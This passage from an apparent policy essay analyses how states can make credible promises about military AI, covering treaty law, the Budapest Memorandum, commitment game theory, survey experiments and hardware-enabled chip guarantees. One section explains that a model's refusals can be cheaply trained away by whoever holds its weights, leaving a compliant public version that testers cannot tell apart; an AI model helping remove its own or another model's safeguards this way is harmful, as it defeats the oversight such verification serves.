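Article 37 makes such a right more durable. The parties cannot revoke or change it without the outside state's consent if it is established that they intended to require that consent. Proving what negotiators intended thirty years earlier is difficult, so the treaty should state the requirement explicitly. A party might still leave the treaty, so the text should also specify how long its duty to outside states continues after it withdraws.

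A state with a legal right may also be unable to get a hearing, because the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have consented. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, and it does so with exceptions. France withdrew its acceptance in January 1974, while Australia's case against it was pending. A treaty can solve this with a clause that lets outside states take disputes to the Court.

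### What Resolution 984 added

Governments have tried approaches between a lone declaration and a treaty, making promises together and having the Security Council respond to them. According to the International Law Commission, Ukraine thought in 1995 that a joint declaration by the nuclear powers might have had more "psychological and political authority" than five separate ones. Joint wording also makes it harder for one state to reinterpret its promise quietly. But it adds no legal force by itself, since each signatory must still intend to be bound. If they all do, the text may be a treaty even if it is called something else.

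In his RSIS paper, Cleobury described unilateral declarations as useful but not legally binding, and easy to revoke at any time. He argued that a Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 984 "would provide some level of legally binding commitment".

Article 25 of the Charter requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, but much of what the Council adopts is not a decision in this sense. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that whether a resolution binds depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter articles the Council invoked. In Resolution 984, headed *Security Assurances*, the Council "takes note with appreciation" of the five statements and "recognizes" that non-nuclear members of the NPT have a legitimate interest in assurances. It also "invites" states to help a victim of nuclear attack and "urges" negotiations on disarmament,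 but it does not "decide" anything.

The resolution comes closest to imposing a duty in its third paragraph, where the Council recognises that its nuclear-armed members "will bring the matter immediately" to it after a nuclear attack or threat. This repeats what the five had already announced. Aita (1995), in *Security Council Gives Assurances in Case of Nuclear Attack*, a US government news report from the day of the vote, described the contents as measures the five "would consider undertaking". Reaching Critical Will's *Negative security assurances* points out that the resolution's own assurances are positive ones. The promises not to use nuclear weapons remained in the national statements. Resolution 1887, Cleobury's other model, adds no obligation either, since in it the Council recalled those statements and affirmed that they strengthen the non-proliferation system.

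Cleobury's claim therefore fails if the new resolution copies the old ones. The Council could instead require its permanent members to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, just as Resolution 1540 of 2004 required all states to refrain from helping terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such a resolution would be very hard to escape, because any other permanent member could veto its repeal. That is a good reason to expect that the five would never pass it. If they did, a permanent member that broke it could also veto enforcement.

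A resolution like 984 would still have some legal use, because a court deciding whether a declaration was meant to bind considers reactions such as the unanimous vote that 984 received. But Cleobury underrates the unilateral declaration. The five could give their promises legal force without the Council by adding one sentence to each.

| Form | When it binds the giver | How the giver can leave | Main use to an outside state |
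|---|---|---|---|
| Lone declaration | If it is public, clear and made with intent to be bound | At will if only political; not arbitrarily if binding | It is quick and needs no other state's agreement |
| Joint declaration | By the same test for each giver, or as a treaty if the signatories meant to make one | As for a lone declaration, unless it is a treaty | Common wording is harder to reinterpret alone |
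| Declaration noted by the Security Council | By the same test, unless the Council also decides that the giver must comply | As for a lone declaration, unless the Council has imposed a duty | The vote is evidence that others took the promise seriously |
| Treaty | Once it is in force for that state | Under its withdrawal terms | It can create lasting rights and give access to a court |

### The dispute over a nuclear treaty

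Non-nuclear states have asked for assurances in treaty form for decades. They have obtained such assurances only by region, through protocols to the treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, beginning with Latin America's in 1967. These zones now include 116 countries, according to NTI, but the United States has ratified only the Latin American protocol.

The United States, Britain and France want to stay free to revise their promises. NTI explains that they worry a universal treaty would limit their options in an unforeseen crisis and weaken the nuclear protection they extend to allies. This worry is reasonable on its own terms, because part of what Japan gets from the American alliance is the possibility of a nuclear response to a devastating attack of any kind, and a binding promise to all non-nuclear states would narrow that possibility. The United States has therefore suggested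 working through the regional zones, where it can judge the risks one area at a time.

China and Pakistan want a single binding treaty. China would give up little, because it already claims to follow a policy stricter than any likely text and has no allies under a nuclear umbrella. Pakistan would also give up little, unless the treaty covered nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Their position helps them diplomatically, but it is still fair for a non-nuclear country that gives up its nuclear option by treaty to ask for something equally firm in exchange.

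Khurshid adds in her Lowy Institute article that a convention would not require anyone to move a warhead, and would give countries a reason to stay non-nuclear even when governments change. She cites South Korea, where public support for an independent arsenal is nearly 70%. Her example shows a limit of the proposal, because South Koreans mainly fear North Korea, which is not among the five states expected to sign. Her claim that states give up little strategically by offering credible assurances is also hard to reconcile with the fact that three governments have refused to make them binding.

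A compromise has been available since 2003, when a group of states that favour disarmament proposed a binding text whose assurances could be qualified in certain circumstances. Such a text would answer part of the Western objection, but the non-aligned states want an unconditional promise. Governments also disagree about whether to negotiate within the NPT or at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva.

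The conference had a committee on the subject from 1983 to 1994 and again in 1998, but has not had one since. Its 2026 session opened in January and, according to the Lowy Institute, held thematic discussions but did not negotiate on any item, including assurances, which came up in June. The conference works by consensus, and some members will not let one subject advance unless others do. Pakistan's yearly resolution at the General Assembly has made no more progress. Reaching Critical Will records 120 votes in favour and 57 abstentions in 2011, with NATO and EU states traditionally abstaining, and the committee vote in 2024 was much the same.

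### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine was outside the NPT. It promised in 1992 to join as a non-nuclear state, but its parliament wanted security guarantees first. In November 1994 parliament approved membership on the condition that the nuclear powers sign an international document containing those guarantees.

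On 5 December 1994 the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest containing security promises to Ukraine, and Ukraine joined the NPT the same day. Ukraine was thus outside the treaty while it bargained, but it would have received none of the promises if it had kept the warheads and stayed out.

The other three signatories promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. They reaffirmed their obligation not to threaten or use force against it, and promised not to use any of their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. They also renounced economic coercion and repeated their nuclear assurance, with its exception for attacks made alongside a nuclear-armed state. They committed to seek immediate Security Council action if anyone used nuclear weapons in aggression against Ukraine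 or threatened to do so. All four agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

The signatories left the Budapest Memorandum's legal status unclear. The English text uses "assurances", which the Americans had insisted on, while the Russian and Ukrainian texts use a word that usually means "guarantees". Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN as a treaty in 2014, but a year earlier the US embassy in Minsk had said that the matching memorandum for Belarus was not legally binding.

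Russian troops seized Crimea in late February 2014, and Ukraine called for consultations. The American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris on 5 March. Sergei Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, was in the city but did not attend. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and on 18 March it annexed the peninsula.

Russia offered several defences. President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had been a revolution that created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. But a state keeps its rights and obligations however its government falls. Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia had never undertaken to force part of Ukraine's population to stay in the country against its will. That defence might have worked if the secession had been peaceful, but Russian soldiers had taken control of Crimea before the referendum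 there. Lavrov later claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, which the text contradicts.

On 19 February 2022, with Russian forces massed on the border, President Zelensky said Ukraine was asking for consultations under the memorandum. He warned that if they did not take place or brought no results, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole bargain of 1994. Russia invaded on 24 February, claiming self-defence, and on 27 February Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a higher state of alert.

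### What a binding text could have changed

A ratified treaty in place of the Budapest Memorandum would not have stopped Russia from attacking Ukraine, because Russia ignored the legal duties it already had. The UN Charter forbade the attacks of 2014 and 2022. Russia had also recognised Ukraine's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty, which was in force when it took Crimea. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, and Russia continued them.

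A treaty with the same six paragraphs would also not have obliged the United States or Britain to fight, or to do anything else they had not already promised. They had promised to consult, which they did, and to go to the Security Council in the event of nuclear aggression or threats. Ukraine needed different promises, such as a duty to supply weapons within a fixed period, and the American negotiators had been unwilling to commit to defending it.

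If the Budapest Memorandum had been a binding treaty with a clause referring disputes to the International Court of Justice, Ukraine could have sued Russia there over the invasion and claimed damages. Russia would have had to agree to that clause in 1994, when Ukraine still had nuclear warheads to bargain with. Because no treaty allowed Ukraine to sue over the invasion itself, it relied on the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide as a pretext. In February 2024 the Court ruled that it could not judge Russia's use of force under that convention.

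## Why a promise from a much stronger state may not be believed

Russia attacked Ukraine despite the Budapest Memorandum and several treaties that were plainly binding, so a state that receives an assurance must judge whether the giver will still want to keep it, as well as whether it is binding. Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment if its recipient believes that the giver will keep it even when breaking it becomes tempting. A big lead in military AI could make the giver much more tempted to break its promise and weaken the penalties for doing so.

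### Why threats depend on promises

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in 1966 that every threat needs a matching promise. A man who says "One more step and I shoot" also implies that he won't shoot if the other person stops. If he will shoot anyway, the other person may as well keep walking. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), think that scholars have neglected the promise. They believe it helps to explain why threats by the United States so often fail, even though it has the strongest armed forces in the world.

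Iraq after the first Gulf War is one example. Tariq Aziz, a senior minister under Saddam Hussein, complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another American attack, whether or not it complied. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises a paper in which Reid Pauly examines the same problem in the Iranian nuclear negotiations and calls it the assurance dilemma.

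An assurance that depends on abstention contains a mild threat, because a state that acquires the forbidden weapons loses its protection. Schelling thought assurances were easier to believe when the giver only wanted others to leave things as they were, since it was already doing nothing to them. If the giver demands that they move back a mile, it must also promise not to demand a second mile, and only a long record of keeping its word can make that promise believable. An outside state that has never owned autonomous weapons therefore has less to fear from an AI assurance than one that must first scrap a fleet of drones, which would leave it weaker if the giver returned with a new demand.

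Threats and promises also burden their makers at different times. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* explain that a threat has to be carried out if it fails to influence the other side, while a promise has to be carried out when it works. The giver of an assurance may therefore want to back out just after the recipient has done its part.

### When a state keeps its promise

A state that makes a promise has reason to keep it as long as it would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. The losses could include trade, allies and reputation.

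Suppose a small country abstains from autonomous weapons, and a stronger neighbour promises not to use them against it. Today the neighbour would gain 5 by sending drones to seize a disputed port, but lose 8 through sanctions and angry allies. (The numbers are invented.) Breaking the promise would leave the neighbour 3 worse off, so it keeps its word. Ten years later it has a large AI lead. Its drones could now take the whole country with few casualties, so it would gain 40. It would lose only 4, because other governments depend on its technology and hesitate to punish it. Breaking the promise would now leave the neighbour 36 better off, although the promise's text and legal force have not changed.

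The promise could fail long before the lead is complete. If R falls and G rises at a steady rate over the ten years, they are equal after about nine months. A real lead is unlikely to grow so steadily, but the example shows that a promise with a thin margin can fail even without a decisive strategic advantage.

Writers who expect such an advantage think that G will become far larger than this. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the weapons they imagine include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. A state with such weapons would have little reason to fear the part of R that other armed forces could inflict.

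### Four kinds of costly signal

The giver can try to raise R, or to convince the recipient that it has no interest in G. Game theorists call simply saying so cheap talk, because a lying government would say the same. A costly signal is an act whose cost reveals the sender's intentions or changes its later incentives. Patell and Guest, in their case for American restraint, use a scheme from the political scientist Kai Quek that sorts signals by when the giver bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later.

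| Signal | When the giver pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the giver pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass the government if it broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a research centre on keeping military AI within agreed limits |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Running that centre every year |
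| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the giver recovers the money if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by another country |

A single act can combine several of these. A government that moves troops to the border to show it will fight has already paid for the fuel, a sunk cost, and has also made fighting easier and retreat more embarrassing.

Most assurances work by tying hands, and much of R then consists of audience costs, the damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that these would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish one another over years of repeated dealings, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need to deal with them. The United States would still lose something by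 breaking its promise, because it would have to rule others by force when it could have grown rich in peace, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small by itself to make the promise believable.

### Why an aggressive state can pay a sunk cost

A sunk cost does not change the later decision. Suppose the strong neighbour spends 10 on the research centre before it gains its lead. If it then keeps its promise, it has lost 10. If it breaks the promise, it gains 40 but loses 4 as well as the 10, which leaves it with 26. Breaking the promise therefore leaves it 36 better off than keeping it, the same as without the centre.

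Patell and Guest show in their appendix why the spending doesn't distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one, which would also be willing to pay. They use a short game adapted from James Fearon and Robert Powell's work on the causes of war. In the game, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack before the leading state gains its AI lead. If the rival doesn't attack, the leading state gains the lead and chooses whether to use it to destroy the rival's independence.

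Each side would lose c in a war. An aggressive state would gain V<sub>D</sub> from using its lead, while a restrained state would gain nothing. Suppose c is 10 and V<sub>D</sub> is 40, and the rival will attack unless it sees the stronger state spend money to signal restraint. A restrained state would spend up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would spend up to 50, because peace saves it 10 and later brings it 40. Any amount large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the money spent.

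Installment costs fail in the game too, because the giver pays them whatever it does. In practice a government can stop paying, and closing the research centre might give the recipient some warning. Patell and Guest also suggest that a sunk cost could strengthen a public pledge a little, because voters may dislike a government that wasted their money and then broke its word.

Tying hands and reducible costs work better, because the giver loses something only if it breaks the promise. In the game, an aggressive state keeps its promise if the penalty, m, is at least V<sub>D</sub>, which is 40 here. This is the same comparison as R with G, in different notation. The rival still can't tell which kind of state it faces, because an aggressive state also makes the pledge in order to avoid a war. But if the penalty would hold back either kind, the rival doesn't need to know. A recipient should therefore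 give more weight to the size of the penalty than to how sincere the giver sounds.

An aggressive state reveals itself by refusing to make the pledge only if two conditions hold. It must fear losing its lead later so much that it would rather fight now than leave the lead unused, and the penalty must be at least V<sub>D</sub> plus c, or 50 in this example. Few recipients could count on both conditions.

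Reducible costs have the advantage that voters and foreign governments don't have to enforce them. Patell and Guest discuss putting American assets in escrow with a third party, but they find it hard to say how large the deposit should be. If AI makes the American economy grow enormously, a sum that looks huge today may look trivial by the time the United States is tempted to break its promise.

### Growing power and preventive war

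A signal that would restrain the United States today may not restrain it once it has far greater wealth and weapons, and the decision to keep the promise will be made then. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why war can result when a state can't make a believable promise. States sometimes fight because each has a reason to hide or lie about its strength or willingness to fight. In that case, a more generous offer makes war less likely. But states can also fight when neither is hiding anything, if one is about to become much stronger and can't commit to not exploiting its new strength.

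Suppose a leading state and its rival are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, each would expect to get half and suffer 10 in damage, for a net 40. Both would do better under a lasting promise that gave the rival 45 and the leading state 55. Once the leading state has its AI, however, the rival could get no more than 5 by fighting, and the leading state would have little reason to keep giving it 45. The rival expects this, so it fights now for its 40. Powell concludes that if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the side that was once weak is certain to want to break its promise.

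Powell's argument also covers bargaining over things that affect later bargaining power, and abstention from military AI is one of them. A capable state that gives up its autonomous weapons in return for an assurance also gives up part of its ability to enforce the assurance.

Preventive wars may be rarer than this suggests. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises work by Monteiro and Alexandre Debs on shifts in power that come from military investment, as most large and rapid shifts do. If a rival can see the investment, the state knows that investing would provoke an attack, so it decides not to. War becomes possible only when the rival is unsure what the state is building. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, which says its nuclear programme is peaceful but would say so even if it were not.

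AI does not fit this account well. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government project to build superintelligence would probably be too big to hide. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this should deter a government from starting one. But a rival can see a data centre without knowing what runs inside it. Companies are also building these centres for profit, and would have built many of them even if no army had wanted AI.

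Katzke and Futerman think a rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. The rival would have to act before the AI was finished, because an attack afterwards would be hopeless. Katzke and Futerman take the claim that AI will bring such an advantage from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They don't make that prediction themselves, but they argue that anyone who believes it should expect the race to be extremely dangerous.

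### Changing intentions

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling retells a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which an anarchist chemist carries explosives so that the police won't dare to arrest him. The chemist says the explosives protect him only if the police believe he is the kind of man who would set them off. A state that relies on an assurance needs the opposite belief, that a government able to attack is not the kind that would, even though governments and the people in them change.

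Patell and Guest use the term "type shift problem" for the risk that a restrained state later becomes aggressive. In their appendix, this happens with probability p before the state's lead arrives. If the rival waits, its expected loss is p times V<sub>B</sub>, the value of its independence. If it attacks now, it loses c, so it holds back only if p is no greater than c divided by V<sub>B</sub>. With c at 10 and V<sub>B</sub> at 100, the limit is 10%. A rival that saw a 2% chance each year of a lasting turn to aggression would reach that limit in the sixth year.

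The formula assumes that a state that has turned aggressive will break its promise. Patell and Guest use it to show how tying hands can fail, but in their earlier result the penalty was large enough to restrain even an aggressive state, so a change of intentions wouldn't matter. Such a change matters if the promise rests mainly on goodwill, or if the new leaders value domination more than anyone expected when setting the penalty. That could easily happen, because no official has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring. A rival therefore can't learn from anyone's record how they would use it, and may well assume the worst.

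### Libya, 2003 to 2011

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with the United States and Britain. According to Cebul and colleagues, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. In February 2011 he used force against an uprising. The following month the UN Security Council authorised states to protect Libyan civilians, and the United States and its allies began bombing his forces. President Obama, President Sarkozy and Prime Minister Cameron wrote in April that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

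Cebul and colleagues say that the United States "arguably" went back on its assurances to Libya, and the word is fair. In the United States' defence, the 2003 bargain was about weapons, while the 2011 attack was about Gaddafi's treatment of his own people. The Security Council had also approved the use of force, with Russia and China abstaining. This is a good defence of the first days of bombing, which stopped Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi, but a weaker one of the months of air strikes that helped the rebels reach Tripoli. A promise not to seek regime change is also of little use to a regime if it lapses when the regime is in trouble.

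The United States was overwhelmingly stronger than Libya both in 2003, when Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and in 2011, when the United States attacked, so growing American power can't explain the change. By 2011 the United States had a new president, Libya had an uprising, and attacking Gaddafi seemed both right and low-risk. It is unclear whether keeping the programme would have saved him, because it was at an early stage and Libya might still have had no usable nuclear weapon by 2011. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea said that the Americans had used promises to disarm Libya before attacking it.

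A government drafting an AI assurance could avoid part of this dispute by stating whether the promise applies during operations that the Security Council has authorised. The sample declaration makes no exception for them, so a government that wanted one would have to say so before the recipient gave up anything.

### Two survey experiments

Libya is a single case, and people still disagree about what the Americans promised. Experiments can change one thing at a time. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened to pressure American forces in the region if Washington refused.

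The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over another group of islands, and others that it had later made further demands on Vietnam.

Chinese superiority lowered respondents' confidence in China's assurance by 0.18 on a five-point scale, while a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. Superiority also made China's threat more believable, by 0.40, but a record of restraint had no measurable effect on how believable the threat was. A strong state can therefore gain trust through restraint without making its threats less believable. Respondents who read that China had a record of restraint were about 13% less willing to resist its demand.

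Being stronger helped China on balance, because it raised the credibility of China's threat more than it lowered that of its assurance. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent only half believed the threat at first, so more power could make it more credible. If a target already believes a threat, extra power may do little except make the assurance harder to believe. A small country facing an AI-capable state probably already believes the threat.

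The China that broke its deal in these results had also bullied Vietnam, so respondents may have been reacting to the bullying rather than to the broken promise. A second experiment, in May 2024, separated the two. 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also learned that the build-up went against the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

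For China, that extra information lowered belief in its future commitments by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share who expected to believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, belief fell by only 0.16 on the scale, and the 5-point fall in the share of believers was not statistically significant. Americans seem to forgive an ally more easily than a rival. But when the survey asked about trust, support for the new policy and willingness to work with the government, the information did not hurt China's ratings more than Japan's, and most of the effects were too uncertain to draw conclusions from.

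The participants were ordinary Americans, but it is mostly officials who decide whether to trust an assurance. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction, because officials are more used to thinking several moves ahead. Similar answers from a subset of respondents chosen to resemble officials support this, but real officials also have intelligence reports, memories of past dealings and careers at stake. Americans are also used to living in the stronger country, so their answers may be a poor guide to how a government in Nairobi or Hanoi would judge an American promise.

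The effects were also small. China's record towards Vietnam explained only about 2% of the variation in how much people trusted its assurance. The experiments suggest that a state that breaks a promise loses some trust, which is part of R. They can't show whether losing that trust would restrain a government that stood to gain 40.

They also don't show that recipients expect the giver's leader to lose support at home for breaking an assurance. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* comes closer. It reports an experiment in which 1,404 Americans recognised that a foreign leader who backed down in a crisis would lose support among his own public. But the experiment was about threats, and a public that disapproves of a leader for backing down may not mind if he breaks a promise not to attack.

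### Why a rival might still hold back

Patell and Guest's bleakest results depend on a rival being sure that an AI lead will be decisive and that the leading state will want to use it. Real governments are unlikely to be sure of either. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree among themselves about the dangers, but one of them, James Fearon, doubts that AI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a complicated strike in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off any network.

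Karl Mueller, another contributor, shares Patell and Guest's worry that a rival may act on a mistaken belief. Reassurance could therefore be useful even if Fearon is right about the technology, because a promise can change what a frightened government expects.

Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 12% risk, above the 10% limit in the earlier example, so the rival attacks. If a promise lowers the last figure to 40%, the risk falls to 6% and the rival holds back, even though it still thinks the promise could easily fail.

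A promise can prevent an attack only when the risk the rival sees is fairly close to the most it will accept. If the rival thought there was only a 10% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, the risk would be 4% without any promise, and it would not attack anyway. If it were certain of the advantage and of American success, the same promise would lower the risk from 80% to 40%, and it would still attack. Patell and Guest are probably right that governments are nearer the middle than either extreme, though no one can measure how near. American AI companies have said publicly for years that they want to build systems that outperform people at almost everything, and no state has openly bombed them for it.

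The rival may also expect the lead to be temporary. If it might catch up in AI or gain some other advantage, it needs to trust the promise only until then. A promise that would probably hold for five years is much easier to make than one that must hold for ever. But waiting is risky, because the lead may last longer than the rival expected.

### If the recipient can't start a war

These arguments are about rivals, above all China and Russia, which could do terrible damage to the United States if they attacked. Most outside states could not do such damage, and Fearon's argument gives them little reassurance because they have no nuclear weapons for AI to overcome.

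Weaker states also have less to offer in return for a strong promise. Fear of war can make a strong state restrain itself. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its chances of winning a war. In their game, a restrained state gives up as much as 10 in payoff to avoid a war that would reduce its payoff by 10. If the recipient of a promise can't start such a war, even a well-meaning giver doesn't have this reason to give up anything. It may still promise, but it is less likely to accept a heavy penalty for breaking its word.

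On the other hand, AI would change less for a weak state, because the United States could have defeated most small countries long before it had advanced AI. It usually left them alone because it had little to gain, because occupation is expensive, or because its voters dislike casualties. AI would weaken the last two reasons but not the first. A weak promise may therefore be enough for a small country that has nothing the stronger state wants, but a country that controls a strait or a large lithium deposit needs a much stronger one.

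For a weak state, most of R must come from other countries. In the 2018 experiment, Americans judged a Chinese promise to the United States by how China had treated Vietnam. A giver that breaks its word to one small state may likewise lose the trust of others, including some whose cooperation it needs. This is more likely if the giver has publicly made the same promise, in the same words, to many outside states, because each can see that the broken promise was identical to its own. But the second experiment suggests that the giver's allies, whose anger would often hurt it most, might forgive it.

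Weak states sometimes resist when they don't believe an assurance. According to the political scientist Todd Sechser, whom Cebul and colleagues discuss, they may fight wars they expect to lose to deter later demands. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: such states expect more demands whatever they do, so they see no point in giving in to the first. An outside state with the same doubt has less desperate options. It can buy the weapons instead of abstaining, or seek protection from a rival of the state giving the assurance. If it could never have afforded the weapons anyway, it loses little by accepting even a doubtful promise.

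## Measures that make a promise costly or difficult to break

An outside state that doubts a promise can ask the giver to back it with concrete measures. The giver could require more people's consent before anyone breaks the promise, build AI systems that refuse to help break it, or hand over property that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest developed many of these ideas to show how the United States could reassure powerful rivals. A small country, however, may be unable to tell whether a measure is working.

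### Rules inside the giver's government

The easiest measure is to write the promise into the armed forces' own rules. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review most new ones. The directive covers how the weapons work rather than which countries they may attack, so the Pentagon would have to add a sentence barring their use against protected states. Those states could read the sentence, but a defence secretary could delete it in a day or make exceptions in secret orders.

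Patell and Guest also suggest a public policy against first strikes, meaning surprise attacks designed to leave the victim unable to retaliate. They warn that revising the directive might make rivals suspect that the United States had discovered a powerful new use of AI.

A promise is harder to reverse if it is written into law, but a government can still argue that the law does not apply. An American president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to strike Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A 2014 bill to strengthen the rules, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run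 attack might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, in which case the bill would not have covered it.

A law to support an assurance should require a vote in Congress before any attack on a protected state, regardless of how the attack would be carried out or how long it would last. The protected state could follow the public debate. The law would not prevent an attack that Congress supported.

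Presidents can also avoid a public vote by acting covertly. They must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, however, they may tell only eight senior members of Congress, or report afterwards "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest would replace that phrase with a deadline. They would also tighten the rules on Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. The defence secretary can currently limit reports on some of these programmes to a few legislators and their staff, and they would forbid this for weapons developed with AI.

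A foreign government would see the new reporting rule but not the reports, so it would rely on American legislators to notice a breach and object on its behalf, although they answer to American voters.

A president could make a promise harder to break by appointing officials who have defended other countries' sovereignty throughout their careers. Embassies already study such records closely, but the next president can replace those officials. Rules on who can use AI models without their usual restrictions would outlast an appointee. Patell and Guest suggest allowing as few people as possible to do so, and monitoring anyone who removes the restrictions. The government could adopt such rules now, but outsiders would find them harder to watch than appointments, and could not tell whether anyone was following them.

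### Telling AI systems to respect sovereignty

In a model specification, a developer sets out how its AI system should behave. The developer trains the system to follow the document, for example by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications, so that a system would refuse to help plan an invasion even if a general asked it to.

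The recipient could read the specification and test the public version of the model. If the model readily helped plan a coup in the recipient's capital, the measure would have failed. If it refused, the recipient would learn little about the copy that the giver's army uses.

The main problem is that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. An army that runs the model on its own computers has the weights or can demand them. It could retrain its own copy and leave the public version and its specification unchanged, so a foreign tester would see no difference.

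The recipient also cannot test a model that the giver has never disclosed. Even a model that complies with the restriction could help build a successor without it, or design a better drone motor for researchers who don't mention a military use. Developers could try to make models pass the restriction on to their successors, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is feasible or wise, because people may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a dangerous mistake.

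### How a hardware-enabled guarantee works

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a mechanism on an AI chip that proves or limits what the chip is used for. It could make retraining harder to hide, because the chips used for it would record it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious version, called flexHEG.

A state could cheat by adding a hidden flaw to chips before anyone uses them, so Aarne and Petrie propose keeping cameras and inspectors from each major bloc at every production site. Finished parts would travel in tamper-evident packaging to randomly chosen testing facilities. Buyers would receive a random selection of chips, so a cheating state could not arrange to buy the altered ones.

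Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could record what the chip was doing. The processor's design would be public so that experts anywhere could look for flaws.

To prove how the chips were used, the processors in a data centre would combine their records and issue a short statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations. They would sign it with secret keys stored inside the enclosures. Anyone with the matching public keys could check the signatures without learning how the model worked or the exact number of operations.

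If someone tried to open a chip's enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wiped its keys, so the chip could no longer sign anything. The mechanism could also blow microscopic fuses and destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a broken seal is enough to expose a government that wants to cheat secretly, but would not stop one that had decided to cheat openly. A guarantee about future conduct therefore needs chips that stop working when someone attacks them.

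The processors could also block forbidden work automatically. Several states would have to approve any change to the rules, and a chip that missed its regular update would shut down. Petrie and colleagues think this would help smaller states trust stronger ones, because the state giving the assurance could not cancel the rules alone. That state could still make new chips without the processors, but doing so would take time and might give some warning.

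Many promises about military AI are hard to turn into rules that a chip can enforce. A search for flaws in power-station software looks the same whether the engineer intends to repair them or exploit them. An army might also replace the chip that enforces the promise in a drone with an ordinary one when war begins.

### The chance of catching altered chips

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in every thousand. Suppose a cheat has slipped n altered chips into production, and inspectors examine each chip with probability p. One altered chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of examining at least one is therefore:

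1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If one in 1,000 chips has been altered, a random sample of 1,000 chips has about a 37% chance of containing no altered chips and a 63% chance of containing at least one. Aarne and Petrie also give 63%, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the probability that no altered chip is sampled.

| Altered chips | Share examined | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
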